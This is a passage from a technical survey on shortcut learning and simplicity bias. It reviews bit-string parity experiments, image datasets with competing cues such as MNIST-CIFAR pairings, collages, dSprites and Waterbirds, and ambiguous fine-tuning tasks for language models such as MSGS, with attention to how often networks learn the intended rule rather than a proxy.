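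At a comparable training loss, networks trained with Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and those trained with SGD reached 89.6%. A network that copied the proxy bit would score 90% on data with λ = 0.9. The decoded correlation for the intended rule was 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with SGD. For the proxy, it was 0.36 with Adam and 0.78 with SGD.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove a similar difference in a simpler setting, where a two-layer network classifies clusters of points in a plane. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but using both works better. Under gradient descent, every neuron aligns with the first coordinate, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Under a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, some neurons use both coordinates, and the boundary bends towards the best possible one.

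In the bit-string experiment, however, a tenth of the examples contradicted the proxy, and Adam may have made better use of them. So the result doesn't show that Adam would learn the harder rule more often at λ = 1, but it is a good reason not to assume that a count from one optimiser holds for another.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

The agreement rate and the degree correspond to two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. **Predictivity** is how often a feature alone gives the right training label. **Availability** is how easily a learner extracts and uses the feature, apart from its predictivity. In Qiu and colleagues' task, the intended rule has a predictivity of 1 and the proxy has a predictivity of λ, and each rule's degree affects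 its availability.

Hermann and colleagues vary the two properties independently, using continuous features instead of bits. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one per feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The probability that a number's sign gives the right class depends only on μ, and is 90% when μ = 1.28.

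The program turns the two hidden numbers into the network's input by multiplying each one by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor, then adding the results. More amplification makes a feature larger in the input but leaves its sign unchanged, so its predictivity stays the same. The program can also make a feature less available by passing it through extra random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo. Hermann and colleagues call this nesting.

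Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the available feature than that classifier did. They called this difference the shortcut bias, measured it on 900 test points spread evenly over the possible pairs of hidden numbers, and averaged it over 10 runs in the main experiments.

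When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. Networks also relied more on a directly embedded feature than on a nested one. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class, an image network relied too heavily on whichever object was larger.

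In their mathematical analysis, very wide two-layer networks have no such bias if the units are linear. For networks of ReLUs, which are nonlinear units that output zero when their input is negative, the direction of the bias depends on amplification multiplied by μ. By this formula, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of one with a predictivity of 0.9 for the bias to favour it. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network.

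The result for linear networks seems to conflict with that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied on a shortcut even though the correct feature was enough on its own. The loss may explain the difference. Puli and colleagues studied a loss that keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, which penalises an output that overshoots its target.

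A designer of bit-string tasks could borrow amplification. For example, scaling one rule's bits from ±1 to ±1.1 would change the rule's availability less than changing its degree by one, which should make the break-even setting easier to find.

### Noisy parities, Transformers and the amount of data

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) sets the predictivity and availability of bit-string features with a rule called noisy k-parity. Each feature is a block of d bits, and its answer is the parity of a hidden subset containing half of them. The learner has to find out which bits are in the subset. There are 70 possible subsets at d = 8, 924 at d = 12 and 12,870 at d = 16, so longer blocks are less available. The parameter α sets the predictivity. The program flips one of the relevant bits in a fraction 1 − α of the examples, which makes the block give the wrong answer. An input can contain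 several blocks side by side, each with its own d and α.

Paren compared a small Transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. With no noise and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples and 22-bit features from 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. When every batch contained only new examples, it did no better than chance on features of 12 bits or more.

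For an 18-bit feature, the Transformer in the scaled condition trained for 1.25 times as many steps as there were examples, so it saw each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Fixed steps, training | Fixed steps, test | Scaled steps, training | Scaled steps, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.817 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
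| 80,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a fixed number of steps, the Transformer memorised the smallest training set without learning the parity, and it could not fit the largest one at all. With scaled steps, it learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. The extra data slowed training but did not limit what the Transformer could eventually learn.

Paren argues that some slowing remains even when the number of training steps is scaled. On 22-bit features, training accuracy was 0.904 with 24,000 examples but 0.771 with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Test accuracy, however, rose from 0.597 to 0.702. The smaller set's higher training accuracy must therefore have come largely from memorising, which weakens the comparison as evidence about how fast the network learned the rule.

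A count of successful runs would make these results easier to interpret. The two conditions with 8,000 examples are identical, since both use 10,000 steps, yet their test accuracies differ by 0.05. Paren averaged at least five runs per setting. If each of five runs either learned the parity completely or stayed at chance, one success would give an average of 0.6 and two would give 0.7. Many of the intermediate averages are close to those values, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether the runs followed this all-or-nothing pattern.

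When α fell and noise increased, the Transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP, because the MLP often memorised the noisy examples. But the Transformer lost more than the MLP when the blocks grew longer. These differences mattered less in tasks with two features, where one was fixed at 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85 while the other varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature.

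In a harder test, Paren combined five short features, each with a predictivity of only 0.6, with one perfect feature of up to 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, the MLP and the Transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the training data but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the short features had only 2 bits each, the models struggled only once the perfect feature reached 14 bits. Memorising the examples had become a third solution, alongside using the short features or the perfect one. Fresh examples in every batch made memorising impossible, and the MLP improved, but the Transformer often did worse.

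In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) had already studied Transformers and LSTMs, a recurrent design, on functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. By Paren's account, they found that Transformers can learn well from noisy data, but that their simplicity bias is so strong that noise prevents them from learning the right function on some constructed datasets.

Paren's Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, and the two differed in learning rate and in their safeguards against memorising. These choices may partly explain the differences in the results. Both networks were trained with versions of Adam, so the comparison might also look different with SGD.

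### What bit strings offer and what they leave out

Bit strings give the designer almost complete control over the task. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and two parities on separate bits disagree on exactly half of them, so a researcher can test a network on every disambiguating input. The runs also take little computing time. Paren estimates that repeating all 50,000-plus runs would take about 2,000 days on a single modest graphics processor, or roughly an hour per run. At that rate, training 100 seeds at each of ten degrees would take about six weeks on one processor.

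The degree ranks rules only within one family, so comparing the difficulty of a four-bit parity and a 14-bit staircase requires a separate measure, such as code length. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the two rules also use completely separate bits, which real features may not do. Unlike two parities on separate bits, predicting whether code is correct and predicting what an engineer will say about it depend on a shared skill, understanding the code, so learning one helps with the other.

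The largest limitation is that a network that classifies bit strings learns a rule and doesn't act over time, so a count of parities gives only indirect evidence about which goals an agent would learn. These networks also start from random weights, which may limit how well the results apply to large models that have already learned from other data. In Qiu and colleagues' image experiments, networks pretrained on ordinary photographs relied much less on the proxy than networks trained from scratch, even when the proxy was very simple or λ was high.

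## Building image datasets in which two cues predict the label

Each rule for labelling an image usually depends on a cue, such as the colour or shape of an object. Photographs contain more cues than anyone can list, so it is hard to be sure that only two of them predict the label. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies of simplicity bias used partly artificial pictures because features are easier to define in them. The designer has the most control when each cue is a separate picture within the image.

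### Joining two images into one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image in the first class combines a zero with a car, and each image in the second combines a one with a truck. To make an image, a program pads the digit with blank pixels until it is as wide as the photograph and copies it into all three colour channels. It always places the digit above the photograph, so each cue stays in its own half of the image. Within a class, the program should pick the digit and the photograph independently, so that only the class links them. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 joined images for training and 10,000 for testing.

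Shuffling one half at a time gives the disambiguating tests. To shuffle the digits, the program keeps each photograph and its label but replaces the digit with one drawn from either class, so the digit carries no information about the label. A second test set shuffles the photographs and keeps the digits. Different rules would give these accuracies:

| What the network does | No shuffling | Digits shuffled | Photographs shuffled |
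|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the digit | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Follows the photograph | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Gives the second class only if it detects both a one and a truck | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The network in the third row has learned a third solution. A researcher who shuffled only the digits would see 75% and might conclude that the network follows the photograph imperfectly.

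Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and evaluated them by AUC, which measures how well a network's outputs rank one class above the other (1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance). Shuffling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 for every network, while shuffling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.54. Two other pairings of digits and vehicles gave the same result. Shuffling the photographs also barely changed the networks' raw outputs, so the photographs had little effect on how confident the networks were.

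GoogLeNet could learn the photograph rule, reaching 95.4% accuracy on new images when it had only the cars and trucks to learn from. The digits were easier and also allowed slightly higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues did not measure how much simpler the digits were.

### Cues with a countable simplicity

To measure a cue's simplicity precisely, Shah and colleagues built inputs that are lists of 50 numbers, each a separate cue. They define simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different answers) that achieves the best possible accuracy using that cue alone. With a linear cue, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so the boundary needs one piece. With a k-slab cue, the two classes alternate along the number line in k bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces, such as four for five bands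 and six for seven.

One dataset combined a linear cue with 49 five-band cues, and another combined a five-band cue with 49 seven-band cues. Every cue predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest cue. Shuffling that cue reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling the other 49 together left it at 1.00. A network with 2,000 neurons still relied on a single linear cue when there were 249 complex ones. Without the simple cue, networks learned the complex ones to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples.

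Networks trained with Adam ignored the seven-band cues as completely as those trained with SGD. Adam had an advantage in Vasudeva and colleagues' bit-string experiment, but not on these data, where no example contradicted the simple cue.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer network whose input has one linear cue, one three-band cue and many noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input coordinates. The three-band cue is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the other, so its average is zero in both. Early in training, putting more weight on it hurts about as many examples as it helps, much as with the bits of a parity.

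Networks still relied on the simple cue when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the linear cue predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the 49 seven-band cues predicted all of them. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes and kept the best. The resulting networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear cue was shuffled. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data. They had fitted most of the training examples that the linear cue got wrong, presumably by memorising those examples, without learning any of the perfect cues.

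Networks relied on a five-band cue over seven-band cues every time, although the cues' boundaries differ by only two pieces. Such one-sided results are of little use for counting how often networks rely on each cue. When all 50 cues had five bands, networks with different random starting weights relied on different cues. A designer who wants networks to rely on each cue some of the time could therefore start with two cues that have the same number of bands and widen the gaps between the bands of one. This would change how easy that cue is to learn in much smaller steps than adding bands would.

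### Collages of four images

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the joined images to collages of four blocks. Each collage contains an MNIST digit (zero or one), a photographed house number (zero or one), a piece of clothing (a pullover or a coat) and a vehicle (a car or a truck). All four blocks are greyscale, and each one predicts the label in the 51,200 training collages. Each of the four test sets randomizes the contents of three blocks, so only the fourth still predicts the label. Another version puts the blocks in random order, so researchers can check that a result does not depend on a fixed layout.

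They trained ordinary networks in groups of 32 with different seeds and recorded the best accuracy in each group on each test set. For comparison, they also trained networks on data in which only one block was informative.

| Networks | MNIST digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Best of 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
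| Best of 96 networks trained to differ | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Five repetitions gave 160 ordinary networks, all of which used only the MNIST digit. The true frequency of any other outcome is therefore probably below 2%.

The top row shows a weakness in the comparison, because the network learned the vehicle rule to only 68.7% accuracy even without a competing cue. Teney and colleagues shrank each collage to 16 by 16 pixels and used a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 4,400 weights. A network this small probably could not have fitted all the training labels from the vehicles, so the vehicle rule may not have been training-consistent for it. A fairer comparison would need a larger network, or two blocks that the small network can learn equally well.

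### Showing that the losing rule is learnable

The simplest way to check that networks can learn the losing rule is to shuffle the winning cue in the training data, as Teney and colleagues did for the top row of the table. Scimeca and colleagues point out that any network that follows one cue on every combination of cues also fits the training set in which all the cues agree, so a network that passes this check is a valid solution to the original task.

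This check requires the designer to vary the cues separately, which may be impossible with photographs. Methods such as DivDis and D-BAT instead train several models to fit the training labels and encourage them to disagree with one another on unlabelled data. For the joined images, this data could include zeros above trucks.

Teney and colleagues used only the training images. Their method compares networks by their input gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two networks that both use the digit have large gradients on the same pixels. The method trains all the networks together and adds a penalty for each pair whose gradients are similar, so some networks can lower their penalty only by using another block. In all five repetitions with 32 networks, the networks together used all four blocks, and most specialised in one.

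Training the networks one after another failed because each new network differed only slightly from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit, and none relied on a different part of the collage. So a designer who asks only for "a different solution" may get a trivial variation on the rule the first network learned.

Diversity training shows that a solution exists, but does not measure how often ordinary training would find it. Teney and colleagues also picked the best network for each block by its score on that block's test set. Selection frequencies should therefore exclude networks trained this way.

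### Coloured digits

In the coloured-digit task that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues made well known in 2019, the two cues, shape and colour, occupy the same pixels. To build a dataset with agreement rate λ, a program colours digits below five red and the rest green, then switches the colour of a randomly chosen fraction 1 − λ. The disambiguating test set consists of green digits below five and red digits from five up.

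In their 2026 version, Li and colleagues found that networks learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pixels increased the reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. One likely reason is that noise obscures the thin strokes that distinguish digits, whereas colour survives because it is averaged over many pixels. Smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour. Li and colleagues explain this with a theory in which training on the full dataset at once favours the shortcut and small batches favour the correct feature, but the theory assumes that separate parts of the network for the two features have already formed. A designer who compares two conditions should therefore use the same batch size in both.

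Teney and colleagues tried coloured digits early in their project and abandoned them as "ridiculously simple and unrealistic". A red digit appears only in the image's red channel and a green one only in the green channel, so a network can find the class by adding up the pixels in one channel. Using two similar hues, each a mixture of red and green, would make the colour harder to extract without making it less predictive. Varying the difference between the hues could then control the task's complexity.

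### Rendered shapes

Rendering images from scratch lets the designer include more than the two cues in coloured digits and control the shapes, which are fixed in handwriting. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*. Each image shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They made 100 versions of each combination, with random positions and rotations, giving 100,000 images. They controlled how often two features agree by setting the probability that, for example, a triangle is red. At 0.1 the features are unrelated, and at 1 they always go together.

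Hermann and Lampinen tested which features a network represented by freezing it and training a linear classifier to read each feature from one of its layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the classifier could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to read. This order of colour, shape, then texture was the same in both network designs they tried, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The less readable feature was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training, so in those cases training had suppressed it.

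Untrained networks already showed the same order. Designers can therefore predict which cue a trained network will rely on using only a linear classifier on an untrained network, without any training runs on the task itself.

A feature can be readable from a layer even when the network's answers do not depend on it, as with the bit-string networks that retained a proxy they no longer followed. Anyone using these images for a count should therefore also test with images in which the two cues conflict, such as a triangle in the colour that went with squares during training.

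Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks can rely more on an easier feature than on a more accurate one, though they showed this with bit strings, not images. Their networks relied more on a linear feature that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time than on a feature that did so 90% of the time but required comparing bits.

Rendered images can be made easier or harder to classify in several ways. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar images with simpler shapes and textures and no random rotation, which probably made them slightly easier to classify. Rotation should affect shape and texture much more than colour, so the range of rotation angles could serve as a complexity setting. The paper also used images with several objects, where a feature can be a relation between objects, so a simple colour cue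 can be paired with a much harder rule.

### The diagonal design

Scimeca and colleagues generalized this kind of construction. The possible images form a grid with one axis per cue and one value per class along each axis. The training set contains only the diagonal of the grid, where the values of all the cues correspond to the same class. With four cues and three classes, the diagonal has 3 of the 81 combinations, and the other 78 can be used to test which cue a network follows. Image features other than the chosen cues vary at random.

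Scimeca and colleagues' main dataset was an expanded version of dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background. After adding four colours, they had 2,949,120 images, covering every combination of colour, shape, size, orientation and position. They first had to merge some orientation labels, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and identical pictures would otherwise have had different labels.

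A fully connected network and a Vision Transformer showed the strongest preference for colour, following it almost perfectly. ResNet20, a small convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour, size became the preferred cue. If models always follow one cue, a designer can likewise remove it and look for a more even balance among the rest.

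To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity as the size of the smallest ResNet20 that could learn it with less than 1% training error. They also compared how much of the space of possible weights leads to each cue. To do this, they took a network that followed a given cue, changed its weights at random, and retrained it. They considered a cue's "basin of attraction" larger if the network returned to that cue after larger changes.

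| Cue | Reliance in ResNet20 | Basin size | Weights needed to learn the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1st | 1,200 |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3rd | 2nd | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4th | 4th | more than 273,000 |

The complexity estimates match the order of reliance exactly, and the basin sizes match it except that the size and shape cues are swapped. Orientation is a doubtful case because none of the networks in the complexity test could fully learn it, so it may rank last partly because these networks can barely learn the rule.

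Scimeca and colleagues also traced curves through weight space from a network that followed colour to one that followed orientation, keeping the training loss near zero throughout. Networks along these curves followed colour until very close to the orientation end. This result and the basin experiment both suggest that solutions based on colour take up much more of the space. But both measure volume indirectly, and the width of a basin around one network or the length of one curve may be a poor guide to volume in a space with thousands of dimensions. The sampling baseline is a more direct measure.

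### Faces and other photographs

Scimeca and colleagues suspected an unlabelled cue in their face photographs, which came from UTKFace, a set of 33,488 images. With two classes, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. An unlabelled cue is plausible because photographs of older and younger people could also differ in lighting, image quality or expression. The designer cannot vary these at random, as they could with rendered shapes.

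Another possible explanation is that the network takes a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity. Such a network would get every training combination right, because the three cues agree there. Over all eight combinations it would match each cue only 75% of the time, so no single cue would explain its answers. Looking at the answers for each combination separately would help distinguish the two explanations. A voting network gives the same answer to nearly every face in a combination, while one that uses an unlabelled cue would probably give mixed answers.

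The designer has even less control in Biased Activity Recognition, a set of photographs that Teney and colleagues used to test their method. The training images show six activities, each in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock. The test images show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues note that nothing in the training data favours the activity over the place, so the labels could equally be names of places. Their ordinary networks averaged 62.0% on the test images, and the best of 64 reached 64.9%. The best network with diversity training reached 67.1%.

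These scores are hard to translate into a selection frequency. If no other activity appeared on ice in training, a network that classifies by place has no definite answer for a climber on ice, so a wrong answer does not show that it used the background. A better test would swap the training locations, so that climbers appear in a place that was paired with another activity.

Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, allows such swaps because its images are photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most but not all of the training birds appear on the matching background, so the agreement rate is below 1. Moving the mismatched images from the training set to the test set would make the task fully underspecified.

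Most of these image results date from 2020 and 2021 and used networks trained from random weights. Current vision models are usually pretrained on many other images, which reduced reliance on the proxy in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. For a model that already recognises trucks, a handwritten 1 may not be so much easier to learn, so researchers need to measure again which cues each model favours before using these datasets to count its training outcomes.

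## Building text and fine-tuning tasks for language models

Text suits underspecified tasks because a sentence can fit both a rule about the order of its words and a rule about its grammatical structure. Before a researcher gives them such a task, most language models have already gone through pretraining, in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. What a model learned in pretraining affects which rule it learns from the smaller dataset.

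### Turning the yes/no question into a task

In McCoy and colleagues' study, every training question fitted both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule. A program generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary. Each sentence ended with a marker showing whether to copy it or turn it into a question.

| Input | Task | Used for | Main auxiliary moves | First auxiliary moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
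| the newts do see my yak who does fly | Question | Training | do the newts see my yak who does fly? | same |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak | Copy | Training | no change | no change |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak | Question | Test | do the newts who don't fly see my yak? | don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |

The copying examples give the network practice with clauses such as "who don't fly" after the subject. Without these examples, a network might fail the test question only because the sentence structure was unfamiliar.

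Most networks rarely produced a whole test question that was correct under either rule, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which for most network designs was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. They left out sentences with two identical auxiliaries, and those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could have answered the latter from grammatical number alone.

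GRUs and LSTMs, two recurrent designs that engineers often treat as interchangeable, gave opposite results. With one form of attention (a mechanism that gives the network access to its record of earlier words), the median share of test questions beginning with the main auxiliary was 0.78 for GRUs and 0.05 for LSTMs. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count word positions. Bounding those values raised the LSTM's median to 0.43, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its median to 0.54.

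A second task gave no evidence that GRUs favour rules about sentence structure. The networks put past-tense sentences into the present, and the training data fitted a verb that agreed with either the subject or the nearest noun. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with the subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. All the ordinary recurrent designs that could do the task followed the nearest noun almost every time, including the GRUs that had moved the main auxiliary. A claim about structural rules in general therefore needs evidence from more than one task.

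McCoy and colleagues also found that disambiguating evidence can easily enter a dataset unnoticed. They trained GRUs on both tasks at once, with questions that clearly supported the structural rule and tense examples that remained ambiguous. When the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries, the median score for agreement with the subject rose from 0.04 to 0.99. They concluded that the networks were probably not applying structure learned in one task to the other, because the question dataset included sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which show the agreement pattern that the designers had removed from the tense examples. A designer therefore has to search all the training data for disambiguating sentences, including material meant for another purpose.

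### The same design for pretrained models

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces MSGS, a set of 20 ambiguous two-class tasks for fine-tuning. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the".

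| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

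All four sentences contain a verb ending in "-ing", so a model can't apply the linguistic rule by looking for that ending and has to identify the main verb. The test sentences also come from different templates, because a classifier can otherwise succeed by memorising a word's position in a template.

Warstadt and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic rule on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. As in other two-class tasks, a score near 0 could come from a mixture of the rules or from guessing. They also fine-tuned every model on each feature separately and discarded results where the score on this control was below 0.7. They had already dropped candidate features that most of their models could not learn at all, such as whether a sentence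 contains antonyms.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a Transformer, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion. Most models passed most of the controls, even after little pretraining. But when both rules fitted all the fine-tuning data, only the public model showed any consistent tendency towards the linguistic rules, and it still often followed the surface ones. The models therefore needed far less pretraining to detect the linguistic features than to develop a tendency to use them.

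Replacing a few training sentences with disambiguating ones shows how strong a model's tendency to follow the surface rule is. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples supported it. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never switched fully. For one pair of features, the public model needed only 10 examples in 10,000. The share of disambiguating examples needed can distinguish two models that both follow the surface rule at λ = 1 and whose scores on the ambiguous task would look the same.

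The results varied greatly with the surface feature. Most models followed the linguistic rule over one based on sentence length, even with no disambiguating examples, but strongly favoured a rule based on capital letters over the linguistic rules. Testing only one of these features could easily have led to a wrong conclusion about surface rules in general.

The public model's mixed results make it the most useful of the 13 for estimating selection frequency. However, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model only three times per task and amount of evidence, each time with a different learning rate, which is too few runs for a reliable estimate. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words also rests on a single public model, whose pretraining text included sources that the others lacked.

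### Removing the evidence from ordinary text

Generated sentences give the designer control, but they are a poor match for the text that children or language models learn from. For their 2026 benchmark, Yang and colleagues instead started with a corpus of speech and simple writing and removed sentences that directly support the correct rule. They then made a second version by putting such sentences back at their natural rate. They trained models from scratch on each version and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

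On yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.7% without the direct evidence and 55.0% with it. At 50 million words, the scores were 53.8% and 54.1%. Some of the above-chance results on this benchmark are therefore only slightly above chance, and a few direct examples made almost no difference to question formation at this scale. GPT-2, an older public model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%.

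That is compatible with MSGS, where 0.1% to 1% of the examples could reverse the outcome, because each of those examples came with a label for the task the model was learning. In ordinary text, a question with two auxiliaries is just another sentence to predict, and the loss depends on every word in it.

Removing the questions also left the corpus with simpler sentences overall, because the questions were relatively complex. Yang and colleagues suggest this may have made learning easier. They acknowledge that the remaining sentences may still provide important cues, so filtering natural text can reduce the disambiguating evidence but cannot guarantee that λ = 1.

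Another of their tests shows how word frequency can distort a result. English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia preferred the correct sentence only 25.6% of the time, far below chance. "Wanna" rarely appears in Wikipedia, so these models were probably relying on associations between the question word and the verb. Someone who saw only the score might have thought the models had learned the opposite rule.

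### Evidence from another language

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on evidence for a rule in one language affects which rule a model learns in another. They trained small Transformers on a first language, then on English text with no sentences that distinguish agreement with the subject (the structural rule) from agreement with the nearest noun. In one condition, half the first-language text contained evidence for the structural rule, and in the other, none did. The difference in English accuracy between the conditions measures how much the evidence carried over.

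They then varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the two languages shared. To remove the overlap, they gave tokens new identities in the second stage, so that even the English word "the" became an unfamiliar symbol. The table gives the gain in percentage points on their main test.

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 |
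| German | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 |
| Russian | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

The English row is the most informative because both stages used the same grammar, yet most of the gain disappeared when the words had new identities. An abstract preference for structural rules should have persisted through that change, so the preference the models learned seems to have depended on particular words.

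The effects are small, since even the best English score on this test was only about 61%. The gain from English also appeared in a second test, built from naturally occurring sentences, but the other languages had no reliable effect there. Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds per condition and, in these comparisons, froze the Transformer's main layers during the second stage. A larger model that updates all its weights may retain more from the first stage.

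### Predicting which feature a model will use

The controls in MSGS show whether a model can learn each feature, but not how easily. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities determine how far a fine-tuned model relies on the intended feature: how extractable that feature is compared with the proxy, and how many training examples count against the proxy by containing it without the intended feature.

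They measure extractability by code length, roughly the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's internal representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly has a short code. Relative extractability is the proxy's code length divided by the intended feature's, so a value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. Because they measure each feature separately, this gives the independent measure of ease that the claim by Geirhos and colleagues requires.

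Lovering and colleagues first tried this with sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature varied.

| Intended feature | Code length, in thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has a repeated number anywhere in a row | 242.20 | 0.001 |
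| First and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

An LSTM learned to use the intended feature "contains 1" without error once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples contradicted the proxy. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, the network still relied on the proxy even when a large share of examples contradicted it. These results support the hypothesis, but the tasks include no intended feature with a relative extractability between 0.002 and 1.259, the range where a designer would look for a break-even setting.

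Their language tasks covered more of the range of relative extractability, with each pairing of a grammatical rule and a proxy providing one level. They fine-tuned several pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairings with proxies such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. They again found statistically significant correlations between relative extractability, evidence and the use of the intended feature. Such a correlation can help a designer choose promising pairs, although it doesn't predict exactly how often a model will use each rule in a new pair.

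*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure outside supervised fine-tuning, to versions of GPT-2 that learned from rewards for the sentiment or toxicity of their text. Its ten pairings had relative extractabilities from 0.19 to 5.64, with several fairly close to 1. The probes that measure code length gave somewhat different values from run to run, so the study averaged five runs. In one pairing, the ratio was 2.06 ± 0.42.

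### Ambiguous prompts

Large language models can also pick up a task through in-context learning, from a few labelled examples in their prompt and without any change to their weights. A designer can make these examples ambiguous in the same way as training data, for instance by using positive reviews that all end in an exclamation mark and negative ones that all end in a full stop. The model's label for a positive review that ends in a full stop then shows whether it used sentiment or punctuation.

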